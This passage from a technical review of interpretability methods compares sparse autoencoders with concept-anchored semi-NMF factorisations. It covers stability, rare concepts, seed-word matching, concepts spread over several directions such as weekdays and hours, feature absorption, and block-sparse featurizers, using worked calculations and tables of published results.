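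With 40 latents active in each run, an overlap of 0.398 means the runs share about 23 of them. The penalty in the third row discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions. It increased the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585 on DINOv2 but reduced the overlap on Pythia.

The second row is a problem for any method that requires non-negative coefficients, including semi-NMF, because allowing negative ones was enough to make the SAE more stable. Nelson and colleagues explain that a non-negative SAE often needs two opposite latents to express what one signed latent can. However, the non-negative TopK version scored higher (0.381 compared with 0.330) when they tried to remove an unwanted signal from a classifier by setting latents to zero. They suggest that zero clearly means "absent" only if coefficients can't be negative. Concept detection also depends on zero having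 that meaning, so the loss of stability may be worth accepting.

A small factorisation avoids the ambiguity in the example. If H has fewer rows than columns and its rows are linearly independent, every input has exactly one best set of non-negative coefficients. This should hold for a few hundred features and several thousand neurons. The coefficients can still be unstable if two features are nearly identical, as an anchored feature and its free copy are, because a small change in the activations then moves weight from one to the other.

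The seed-share constraint does little to prevent instability unless θ_min is high. Two runs can place the anchored feature on opposite sides of u, so the constraint only guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 2θ_min − 1 between them. At a θ_min of 0.4, this bound is −0.2, which is too low to be useful. Guaranteeing a similarity of 0.9 would require a θ_min of 0.95, and the fit could then hardly improve on u.

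### SAEs for known and unknown concepts

Concept anchoring is for people who already know which concept they want. SAEs have done badly at this kind of task. In *Position* (not the similarly titled paper by Song and colleagues), Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that it is the wrong task for SAEs, which are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on ones already specified.

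Two large evaluations found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on the latents of an SAE for the same model. The classifier trained on latents did no better, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the activations, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and finetuning also steered the model better. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

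Peng and colleagues think these results are unsurprising. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. Prompting works well because developers have trained language models to follow instructions. The limit on information also applies to an anchored factorisation, whose coefficients come from the activations too. A simpler description could still help when labels are scarce, but Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this benefit in SAEs and did not find it.

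Peng and colleagues also describe two successful studies that aimed to discover an unknown concept. Movva and colleagues (2025) wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, prompting or counts of short phrases did. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme.

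Errors in a latent also matter less for discovery than for detection. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label the headlines for protests directly and test the idea without the SAE. A latent that misses half of these headlines may still lead to the right hypothesis, but it would be a bad protest detector.

The distinction fits the studies well, but it rests on only a few of them, and one of the paper's two lead authors also led the main study. Some of the SAEs' success at discovery may also reflect weaker competing methods. Logistic regression and prompting are hard to beat on a named concept, while fewer methods can list candidate concepts when none is given.

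Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work with known concepts, such as steering, the more important problem, in which case SAEs' strength at discovery does little to make up for their weakness there. They also point to newer work in which SAEs did better on known concepts. The failure at steering, for example, may be partly due to the choice of latent. AxBench steered with the latent that best predicted the concept in text, and Arad and colleagues found that such latents often have little effect on what the model writes.

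Evidence from 2026, including the bird-photograph results of Klotz and colleagues, does not overturn the negative results for detection. Nelson and colleagues tested their four SAE versions with SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. All four recovered named concepts with an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909, so greater stability did not improve detection. Because they compared only SAEs, their results can't show whether a simpler method would have done better.

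### Coverage or names

An analyst who becomes interested in a second concept only has to search the trained SAE's latents again, and may notice other concepts that nobody thought to look for. However, a given concept is not guaranteed to have a latent. Templeton and colleagues, for example, could not find latents for some London boroughs.

An anchored factorisation reserves a feature for each chosen concept from the start, but adding a concept requires a new fit. Published work also gives little reason to expect the method to scale to thousands of features. The free features can still reveal unexpected structure, though in less detail. The anchors may also hide how the network groups concepts. If it groups medicine with veterinary care and separates it from psychiatry, a feature held close to the analyst's idea of medicine will make that grouping harder to see. Reserving a feature for a concept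 also does not ensure that changing the feature will steer the model.

An analyst could use both methods, first searching an SAE for an unexpected concept and then taking seed words from the texts that most activate its latent. This would combine broad coverage with a named feature, but the seed list would have the same gaps as the latent. For example, if the list were based on the latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily", it would probably leave out "Lily" too.

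## When the concept is rare

Anchoring is most attractive for concepts that an unsupervised method would miss, and rare concepts are among the easiest to miss. An anchor keeps more common material from displacing a rare concept. But the method still has to estimate the concept's direction from a few passages, and seed words become worse at finding those passages as the concept gets rarer.

### What the loss rewards

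A reconstruction loss averages the squared error over all inputs, so a concept's contribution is proportional to its frequency times its energy (the squared length of what it adds to an activation vector). Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs and has an energy of 5. Leaving it out adds 5/10,000 = 0.0005 to the mean error. If the same feature instead refines something present in 10% of inputs and cuts the squared error there by 0.1, it lowers the mean error by 0.01, which is 20 times as much. A fit with one feature left to place will therefore use it for the refinement and leave out the rare concept.

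An SAE neglects rare concepts in favor of common ones because it has too few latents, not because of its sparsity penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, a latent for the rare concept lowers the loss by (√5 − ½)², or about 3.0, each time the concept occurs, even after the latent's own penalty. Frequency scales the reduction in reconstruction error and the penalty equally, so representing any such concept would lower the loss if latents were unlimited.

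Researchers can check this on artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) introduced a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, some of which overlap, occur together or form hierarchies. They call it a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 features and assumes that SAEs with 4,096 latents learn roughly the first 4,096 and leave the other 12,288 unrepresented.

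### A billion latents for one in a billion tokens?

Templeton and colleagues report, as a key result, what appears to be a systematic relationship between a concept's frequency and the dictionary size needed to find it. This is an empirical pattern in SAEs trained on one model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) credits them with a stronger rule of thumb, that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens may need an SAE with a billion latents, as does a reader in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*.

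The rule would hold if latents went to concepts in order of frequency and the k-th most common concept occurred at a rate of about 1/k. N latents would then cover concepts down to a frequency of about 1/N, so a concept with a frequency of one in a billion would need about a billion latents. If the rate fell as 1/k² instead, about 32,000 latents would be enough, and if it fell as 1/√k, it would take about 10¹⁸. The rule therefore depends on how concept frequencies are distributed, which nobody knows for a language model.

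The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. The same reader reports training an SAE on a model finetuned on chess, using only chess data, and finding only chess features. A concept that is very rare in general text may be common in a specialised collection.

An anchor reserves a feature for a concept however rare it is, so whether the concept gets a feature no longer depends on dictionary size. But the anchor doesn't supply examples of the concept. If a concept occurs once per billion tokens, collecting 100 occurrences would take 100 billion tokens, far more than can fit in the table that semi-NMF factors.

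### Slow learning of rare features

Training can also stop before the SAE has learned a rare feature. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to small updates. If an isolated feature is active with probability ρ, averaging over inputs multiplies the gradient for its decoder direction by ρ. With the activations held fixed, ordinary gradient descent shrinks the error in that direction in proportion to e^(−ηρt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. A feature active in 1 of 10,000 inputs therefore takes 1,000 times as long to learn as one active in 1 of 10. Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, partly compensates by dividing each update by the typical size of recent gradients. In the paper's simplified case, the rarer feature still takes at least √1,000 (about 32) times as long.

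The remedy is the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution. Here, this means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how often each latent is active and how often each pair is active together. The factor ρ cancels, and every direction approaches its best value at the same rate. The proof assumes that this matrix, which the method computes from its prior expectations, matches the activity the method infers from the data.

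They built this into BeFOND, a sparse coding model without an encoder. It finds the active latents for each input in repeated steps, during which overlapping latents suppress one another. On SynthSAEBench, they gave every method 16,384 latents for 16,384 features and measured the average F1 score on the rarest quarter:

| Method | F1 on rare features | Latents that never activate | F1 after changes to training |
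|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 |
| ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.52 | 149 | not tested |
| Repeated inference with Adam | 0.73 | 570 | not tested |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 0.82 | 2 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | fewer than 1 | not tested |

The first two columns of results are averages over three runs. The last column comes from single runs in which Vafaii and colleagues revived or prevented inactive latents and retuned the sparsity and learning rate. These changes nearly quadrupled the JumpReLU score, which means that much of the original gap came from the training recipe. The comparison with Adam is more favourable to the natural gradient because both methods infer their latents in repeated steps, although they differ in other settings too. The Matching Pursuit result is surprising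 because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had warned that this SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, can exploit overlap between features to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

Even the least common features, with a probability of 1 in 2,000, occurred around 100,000 times in the roughly 200 million training samples. The experiment therefore tests whether a method is slow to learn when examples are plentiful, whereas an analyst with a rare concept may have only a hundred. On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND beat the other SAEs at selective intervention and, by a smaller margin, at detecting concepts with a single latent, but these scores don't separate rare concepts from common ones. BeFOND's current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE.

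Semi-NMF already avoids the slow updates. Its regression step for H multiplies by the inverse of WᵀW, which reflects how often features are active and occur together. For given coefficients, this step moves every feature directly to its best direction, however rarely the feature is active. A rare concept still has to compete for features, and it still has few examples.

Klotz and colleagues attribute the failed match for purple underparts in the bird photographs to the small number of purple birds the SAE had to learn from. But this SAE also had only 256 latents, too few to give each of the 312 attributes its own. A larger dictionary would help only with the second problem, and one failed match isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

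### What an anchor changes

Anchoring changes the competition for features. With a cap of zero, the anchored feature can't reduce the error in any passage without a seed word, so it can't be used for a refinement that applies to 10% of all inputs. The seed-share constraint also keeps its direction near u, the seed direction. When the concept is rare, a free feature is also less likely to duplicate the anchored one, because the copy would be worth only 0.0005 and refinements worth 0.01 are available.

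The examples that determine the direction stay the same. Suppose the concept has an energy of 5, and everything else in an activation vector varies independently between examples with a total variance of 95. A difference in means computed from m examples and plenty of ordinary text then contains the concept's direction, with squared length 5, and noise with a squared length of about 95/m. Its cosine similarity with the true direction is about

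√(5 / (5 + 95/m)),

or 0.59 for 10 examples, 0.92 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. Tokens from the same passage share much of their content, so 100 tokens from one passage are worth far fewer than 100 examples.

A factorisation could improve on this by assigning some of the other content to free features. If those features accounted for 70% of the variance of 95, ten examples would give a cosine of 0.80 instead of 0.59. This would be an advantage over difference in means, provided the free features don't also absorb part of the concept, but no experiment has measured it.

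### When most seed matches are wrong

The calculation above assumes correct examples. Suppose 60% of the inputs with the concept contain a seed word (the recall), as do 0.1% of all other inputs (the false-match rate). If a share p of inputs has the concept, the share of seed matches that are correct is

π = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.001(1 − p)).

The table applies this to a million inputs:

| Concept occurs in | Correct matches | False matches | Share correct | Worth how many correct examples |
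|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 6,000 | 990 | 86% | 5,150 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 600 | 999 | 38% | 225 |
| 1 of 10,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 3.4 |

The same list works well for the common concept but is almost useless for the rare one. Its false-match rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%, to get back to 86% at 1 in 10,000. This problem didn't arise in Ebrahimi and Peltonen's test with injected words, because about one comment in ten contained the subject.

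The last column gives the number of correct examples whose average would estimate u as accurately as the matches do. This number is Nπ² if the false matches have nothing in common, because they multiply the concept's contribution to the average by π, while averaging over all N matches reduces the noise. For the rare concept it is 3.4, although 60 of the matched passages are correct.

False matches do more harm when they share a subject. Suppose they all use a seed word in the same wrong sense, and that sense has a direction perpendicular to the concept's and equal in length. If the concept appears in 1 in 10,000 inputs, u would be 94 parts wrong sense and 6 parts concept. The true direction would then have a seed share of only 0.004, so a limit of 0.4 would exclude it and accept the wrong sense. In this worst case, the true direction passes the limit only if at least 45% of matches are correct.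 With this list, that requires the concept to appear in at least 1 in about 740 inputs.

### More weight or more text

An analyst can oversample by repeating the passages that contain seed words. Twenty copies of each would raise the rare concept's contribution from 0.0005 to about 0.01, the same as the common refinement's. Under squared error, multiplying the rows by √20 has the same effect without the extra storage, but the cap must then apply to the coefficients divided by √20. Neither method adds information, so ten examples repeated twenty times still give a cosine of about 0.59. If 94% of the matches are wrong, oversampling also increases the influence of those wrong passages.

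Muhamed and colleagues reweight examples without seed words, using a tilted loss:

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ)],

where Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on example i, N is the number of examples in the batch and t is the tilt. Near t = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the mean gives the last example a quarter of the influence on the update, while a tilt of 1 gives it 71%. In a small test, a very large tilt lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. Muhamed and colleagues also warn of numerical instability and slower convergence. And a high loss only shows that the SAE reconstructs an example badly, so garbled text could gain as much weight as a rare concept.

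New text helps more, because it adds examples. Muhamed and colleagues proposed specialised SAEs, which are trained first on general text and then on one domain. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of seed text to retrieve 13.9 million similar tokens from a web collection. Retrieval by learned embeddings worked better than matching words, especially when they tested the SAE on another kind of physics text. Seed lists also match words, so they may have the same weakness. The specialised SAE's latents promoted a larger share of rare physics tokens, although promoting a token doesn't show that a latent detects the concept.

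In a second test, they removed gender information from a classifier for professions. Accuracy on the worst-served group, such as male nurses, was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. After they retrained the classifier, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so most of the advantage disappeared. Gender is also not rare in biographies, so this tests specialisation more than rarity.

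*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for training SAEs on single domains instead of building ever larger general dictionaries, and reports medical latents that are more specific and interpretable than Gemma Scope's. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) adapts an existing SAE to a new domain through boosting, which usually means training an additional model on the errors of the first.

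For an anchored factorisation, a focused corpus would also improve the seed matches. If retrieval makes the concept a hundred times more common, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the share of correct matches rises from 5.7% to 86%. But related texts use related words, which can cause more false matches. If the false-match rate rises to 1%, only 38% of matches are correct. The corpus must also keep some text without the concept. In a collection entirely about medicine, a rare disease can stand out from the background, but medicine itself can't because it is present everywhere. Retrieval also finds only text that resembles the seed text.

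A longer seed list raises recall but usually adds false matches. Suppose a concept appears in 1 in 10,000 passages. If more words raise recall from 60% to 80% and the false-match rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of matches that are correct falls from 5.7% to 3.8%. A short list of very specific words, with 20% recall and a false-match rate of 0.001%, finds only 20 correct passages in a million, but 67% of its matches are correct. These 30 matches are about as useful as 13 correct examples, compared with 3.4 for the original list. High recall matters more for the cap, because every concept passage that the list misses is wrongly capped. An analyst could therefore compute u from a short, strict list and use a longer one to decide which passages to exempt from the cap.

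### A few labelled examples

When a concept is this rare, reading the matches may be the best use of an analyst's time. The original list matches about 1,060 passages in a million. An analyst who reads them all and keeps the 60 correct ones can compute a difference in means with a cosine of about 0.87 to the true direction, compared with 0.39 for the unread matches. Even four correct examples would give a slightly better estimate than all 1,060 unread matches. The comparison group needs no labels because only 1 in 10,000 ordinary passages contains the concept.

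Difference in means is then the better choice if the analyst wants a single direction for detection or steering and can collect even a few dozen correct examples. An anchored fit is more useful when seed matches are mostly correct, or when the concept is common enough to divide into parts. With ten examples and a seed-share limit of 0.4, up to 60% of the feature's squared length can fit whatever else those ten passages share. An analyst who still wants a factorisation, to separate the concept from others that occur with it, can use the labelled direction as u and set a much higher limit. A handful of examples can also guide retrieval. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to collect 8 million tokens for their test on professions.

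If the analyst uses 40 of the 60 correct passages to find the direction and the feature detects 16 of the 20 held back for testing, its recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The false alarm rate needs a far more precise estimate. If 1 in 10,000 inputs contains the concept, a detector that finds 90% of those inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 111 false alarms for every correct detection. The false alarm rate is easy to measure, because almost any ordinary text lacks the concept and the analyst only has to read the passages that the detector flags.

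## When the concept is spread over many directions

A concept can be common and easy to label and still suit anchoring badly, because an anchored feature is one direction and the network may use several directions for the concept. Researchers then call the concept distributed, a word with at least four meanings:

| The concept extends over | Example | Can one anchored feature represent it? |
|---|---|---|
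| Many neurons | "Monday" slightly raises a hundred neurons | Yes |
| Several directions or a curved surface | The hours of the day form a circle | Only what all hours share |
| Several narrower features | Each day of the week has its own feature | Only what all days share |
| Several tokens or layers | "the day after Sunday" | Only if one row of A contains the result |

Spreading a concept over many neurons is harmless when the fit keeps every neuron, since each row of H is already a combination of neurons. But it can be a problem when the fit keeps only some neurons in each feature, as Shafran and colleagues' does. If a concept used ten times as many neurons as the fit keeps, all equally, the trimmed feature would have a tenth of the full direction's squared length and a cosine of only 0.32 with it.

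How the analyst builds the table affects whether a concept spread over several tokens or layers appears in a single row. None of the words in "the day after Sunday" means Monday, but attention may combine them at a later token, where a feature can detect the result. If the parts stay at separate tokens, no row contains the concept. Ecco can join several layers into one row, which helps when a concept is spread over layers but not when it is spread over tokens.

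The other two cases are harder, because a different table would not help.

### The days of the week

Shafran and colleagues found a separate semi-NMF feature for each day of the week and compared the features' strongest neurons. All seven features shared a core of neurons, which hardly overlapped with the neurons of randomly chosen features. The Saturday and Sunday features shared more neurons with each other, as did the features for the five working days. Each day's feature also had some neurons that were not in the other six.

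To find out what these neurons do, the researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified one set of neurons at a time, and measured the change in the logits of the names of the seven days of the week. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against an unchanged token by about 2.7.

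Amplifying the core raised all seven names, by between 4.7 (Sunday) and 6.0 (Friday). The neurons exclusive to a single day had a different effect:

| Exclusive neurons amplified | Change for that day | Average change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −3.1 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.3 |
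| Sunday | +2.6 | −1.2 |

The core makes a day name much more likely but has little effect on which one. It changes the odds between any two days by a factor of 3.7 at most, while Thursday's exclusive neurons raise the odds of Thursday over Monday by a factor of more than 200. The separation isn't perfect, since Thursday's neurons also raise "Wednesday" by 0.6, Saturday's raise "Sunday" by 0.7, and Tuesday's work almost entirely by lowering the other days. The experiment used one prompt and one model, and the table has no random group of neurons for comparison.

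A broader test covered 873 sentences about 50 everyday nouns and their parts or members, such as a car and its tyres. Shafran and colleagues factorised the activations into 500 features and those features into 200 broader ones, then linked each broad "parent" feature to the narrow "child" features that help build it. On average, 46% of the tokens that the children promoted most were also among the parent's top 50 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 37% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen features. Some overlap is expected because the method links features whose directions are related. But on average, more than half of the children's top tokens were not in the parent's top 50, so a broad feature can't fully replace the narrow ones.

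### One anchored feature or seven

A simplified version of the weekday result shows what one anchored feature would keep. In this version, the activation for each day is a shared part c plus a day-specific part eⱼ. The vectors c and the seven eⱼ are mutually perpendicular and have length one, and the days are equally common. The best single direction is the average of the seven activations. It captures 8/14, or 57%, of their total squared length, and its coefficient is the same for every day. A feature with this direction can therefore detect that a text mentions a day and steer the model towards day names, but it can't distinguish Monday from Tuesday or make the model write one rather than the other.

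Seven anchored features with a shared seed list, one for each c + eⱼ, could recover the rest. If the seed direction u is the average day, each of these features has a seed share of 0.57 and passes a limit of 0.4. The exclusive part eⱼ alone has a share of only 0.02 and fails. The constraint therefore excludes the tidier description, with one feature for "day of the week" and seven more that distinguish the days, unless free features supply the exclusive parts.

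How much the days have in common also matters. With seven equally common subtypes, features for whole subtypes pass a limit of 0.4 only if the shared part accounts for at least 30% of each subtype's squared length. If the subtypes share less than that, one seed direction isn't enough for all of them, and the analyst needs a separate list for each subtype or a lower limit.

With too few anchored features, the division of the concept among them becomes arbitrary. Three features can cover the seven days if each takes a group of days, and every such grouping leaves the same reconstruction error. In a real network the errors would not be exactly equal. Since Saturday and Sunday share extra neurons, grouping them should leave less error than grouping Sunday with Wednesday, so a fit may produce a weekend feature. That would be useful to an analyst who wants to know how the network divides the concept,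 but one who wants a feature for each day should supply seven lists.

Li and colleagues' method, which has a group of directions for each label, is the closest published work to using several anchored features with one list. Because the amounts are non-negative, a concept's possible contributions form a cone. Points inside the cone can represent different kinds of animal, and the concept counts as present whenever any of its amounts is positive.

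### Does anchoring prevent splitting and absorption?

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE divides a broad concept into narrow latents. A small SAE may have one latent for days of the week, while a larger one has seven. The sparsity penalty favours splitting, just as it favoured the merged latent for "Lily". Splitting does little harm if the seven latents together cover every day and an analyst knows to combine them.

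Absorption is worse than splitting because it leaves a gap in a latent that seems to cover every day, like the missing "Lily" in the latent for female names. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference using sets of inputs. In splitting, the narrow latents' sets barely overlap and together make up the broad set. In absorption, the broader latent's set leaves out part of the narrower concept.

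Anchoring reserves a direction for the broad concept, so splitting can't remove that direction from the dictionary, but absorption can still happen. Suppose the anchored feature is c and a free feature points along c + e₁, the full direction for Monday. The free feature can reconstruct Monday by itself, leaving the anchored feature with a coefficient of zero there. Neither seed-word constraint rules this out, since one restricts directions and the other sets only an upper limit on coefficients. The check for duplicates probably wouldn't flag the two features either, because their cosine is only 0.71.

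The loss can also be gradual. Suppose the Monday-specific part has strength t, so that the activation is c + t·e₁. The only exact description with these two features has a coefficient of 1 − t on the anchored feature and √2·t on the free one, so as t increases, the text appears to be less about a day of the week.

Requiring a minimum coefficient for the anchored feature in passages with a seed word would counteract this spread, but it would also force the feature to be active where the word has another sense. The covariance penalty that Yang and colleagues use in AlignSAE is more selective. Alternatively, the analyst can count free features that respond to subtypes of the concept as part of the concept and score them together with the anchored feature.

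Absorption is also messier than a specific latent taking tokens from a general one. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using tokens grouped by their first letter or letters, so that every "st" token is also an "s" token. In one SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of these activated a latent for the fragment "st". But that latent also responded to "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". In 99.99% of cases, neither the absorbing latent's set nor the general latent's set contained the other. The SAE had learned its own overlapping concepts, which happened to leave gaps in the human one. Days of the week also had their own latents, often outside the region for "time", so an anchor on "time" would impose a grouping that the SAE had not found.

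### Hierarchies in SAEs

If absorption comes from sparsity, one could train an SAE to keep general and specific latents active together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on images. They say that in a good hierarchy, a child latent should be more specific than its parent, children of one parent should resemble each other, and an active child should imply an active parent. The parent should also activate more strongly as its children do.

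They compared six types of SAE on image representations from three models. One type had a built-in hierarchy. For the others, they constructed one afterwards by linking latents when activity in one usually implied activity in the other. Ordinary TopK SAEs already contained sensible groups. On CLIP, about 2,100 latents formed 225 groups of parents and children. Most hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE that must reconstruct each image at several levels of sparsity, which had more than 1,000 latents at the third level or deeper.

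Even when parent and child features were both active, the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and it resembles the falling coefficient 1 − t above. Matryoshka training reduced ordinary absorption but not soft absorption. Building the hierarchy into the SAE made parents and children activate together more reliably, but the children were often no more specific than their parents. Restricting which features can be active together therefore does not ensure that they have the right meanings.

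In one of their examples, an SAE grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under the same parent. The images have little in common apart from the word "pool", and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions. A seed list containing "pool" would reproduce the mistake.

### Three grades of learning a concept

Combining several latents can also make up for one imprecise latent. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs and distinguish three increasingly strict ways in which a latent, or a group of latents that must all be active, can learn it:

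- In detection, every input with the concept activates the whole group, but other inputs may do so too.
- In separation, no other input in the data activates the whole group.
- In approximation, the group's region also fits the concept closely in parts of activation space where there are no data.

For ReLU SAEs, there are proven conditions for separating a concept from other inputs, stated in terms of convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains the set and every straight line segment between two points in the region. A single latent switches on at one flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of all other inputs. A group of latents can separate the concept if the concept's hull contains none of the other inputs, even if the two hulls overlap. Approximating the concept to any accuracy requires its region to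 be practically convex.

A single temperature axis shows the difference, with cold at −1, mild at 0 and hot at 1. One latent can separate "hot". "Mild" lies between the other two, so it needs two latents, one active above −½ and one active below ½. No group that requires all its latents to be active can separate "extreme temperature", because the line from cold to hot passes through mild. That concept needs a group that counts as active when any of its latents is, with one latent for hot and one for cold.

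These results show what an SAE could represent, but training may not find it. In an artificial test with a concept surrounded by others, the F1 score rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. The gain was large for photographs of tench, a fish (0.446 to 0.768 with five latents), and small for sentences from one-star reviews (0.541 to 0.590 with three). Thirteen of 15 concepts had their best ReLU score with more than one latent. But when TopK SAEs were included, 12 of the 15 did best with a single TopK latent, whose region can have a more complicated shape because whether it activates also depends on the values of the other latents.

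The one-latent condition applies directly to an anchored feature if the analyst detects the concept by projecting activations onto the feature's direction. Coefficients that depend on all features at once can have more complicated boundaries, so the condition does not apply to them, but they are also harder to interpret.

### Curved concepts

Narrow features are a natural description if a concept's subtypes are separate, but some concepts vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for colours, ages and temperatures lie near smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. The activations for the days of the week form a loop. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.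 This suggests that the model uses the positions between the days rather than merely storing seven separate labels.

An SAE can reconstruct such a surface with a small fixed set of latents whose strengths vary from point to point, or with many latents that each respond to one region. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs mix the two approaches, with redundant latents that overlap irregularly. Amplifying one of these latents can push the activation off the surface instead of along it, which may be one reason steering with single latents often fails.

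The seed-share constraint is meant to keep features near the concept, but it also makes the compact solution harder to reach. Suppose each hour of the day is the sum of a shared part of length one along u and a point on a circle of radius one, perpendicular to u. Three non-negative features can reproduce every hour, but they must form a triangle around the circle. At least one corner is then two or more units from the centre, so that feature's seed share is at most 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. With a minimum seed share of 0.4, anchored features alone would split the concept into at least six directions, each close to a different part of the circle.

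### Anchoring a block of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, which replace single directions with small groups of directions called blocks. In the version that Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) study in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, each block consists of b perpendicular unit vectors. These vectors are the rows of a matrix D_g, and the block's coefficients for an activation a are z_g = aD_gᵀ. The model keeps the k blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖ and adds up their contributions z_gD_g.

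Coefficients inside a block may be negative. For example, a block with two directions can represent 6 a.m. as (1, 0), noon as (0, 1) and 6 p.m. as (−1, 0), all with a strength of 1. The strength ‖z_g‖, which is never negative, shows whether the concept is present, and the coefficients show which value it has. On image models, *Structuring Sparsity* reports that blocks describe activations more compactly than single directions, and that the concepts they recover are typically two- to four-dimensional.

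Having room for a concept does not ensure that one block will hold all of it. According to Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that known factors in artificial data could still split across blocks. Chang and Krutsylo therefore supervise the blocks with object masks, which mark the exact part of a photograph that an object occupies. Their training has two stages:

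1. For each of 75 object categories, such as "bird", collect the activations of image patches that the object mostly covers. Use the 12 directions that account for most of their squared length as one block's starting point. Start the other blocks at random, then train the whole model on reconstruction alone.
2. Choose the block that suits each category best and continue training with two further losses. One makes the block reproduce the difference between the average activation on an object and the average on the rest of the image. The other rewards the block for being strong on the object and weak elsewhere.

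The first of these losses computes a difference in means separately for each object and matches it with a block instead of a single direction. The table below shows what each stage contributed with 4,096 blocks, 32 of them active per patch. The second column shows how much of the difference between object and background one block reconstructs, and the third shows how well that block's strength ranks object patches above others.

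| Version | Difference reconstructed | Ranking of object patches | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| Starting directions from masks | 23.6% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| Also the two object losses | 42.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| Also automatic loss weights | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The starting directions mainly help match a block to its object, while the losses double how much of the object the block captures. Some of that doubling is expected, because one of the losses trains almost the same quantity that the second column measures. Even with masks and 12 directions, a single block is far from reconstructing the whole difference. The blocks are also not very sparse, since 32 active blocks use up to 384 coefficients to describe a vector of 768 numbers.

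Other tests depend less directly on the losses. With 75 blocks per method, Chang and Krutsylo asked a language model whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block shared a specific meaning. Its answer was yes in 93.4% of cases for guided blocks, 83.4% for the method of Li and colleagues and 59.9% for unguided blocks. A second language model gave lower scores, but guided blocks still ranked first. At false alarm rates of about 5%, the best guided block for a category detected 90.6% of the pictures that contained the object, compared with 79.6% for Li and colleagues' method. However, Chang and Krutsylo had adapted that method from whole images to patches, which may have lowered its scores.

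Guidance also helped somewhat with categories it left out. When training used labels for only half of the categories, one block detected 66.1% of the pictures with an object from the other half, compared with 57.2% without guidance. The excluded objects could still appear in the training pictures, and their labels were used in choosing the blocks afterwards.

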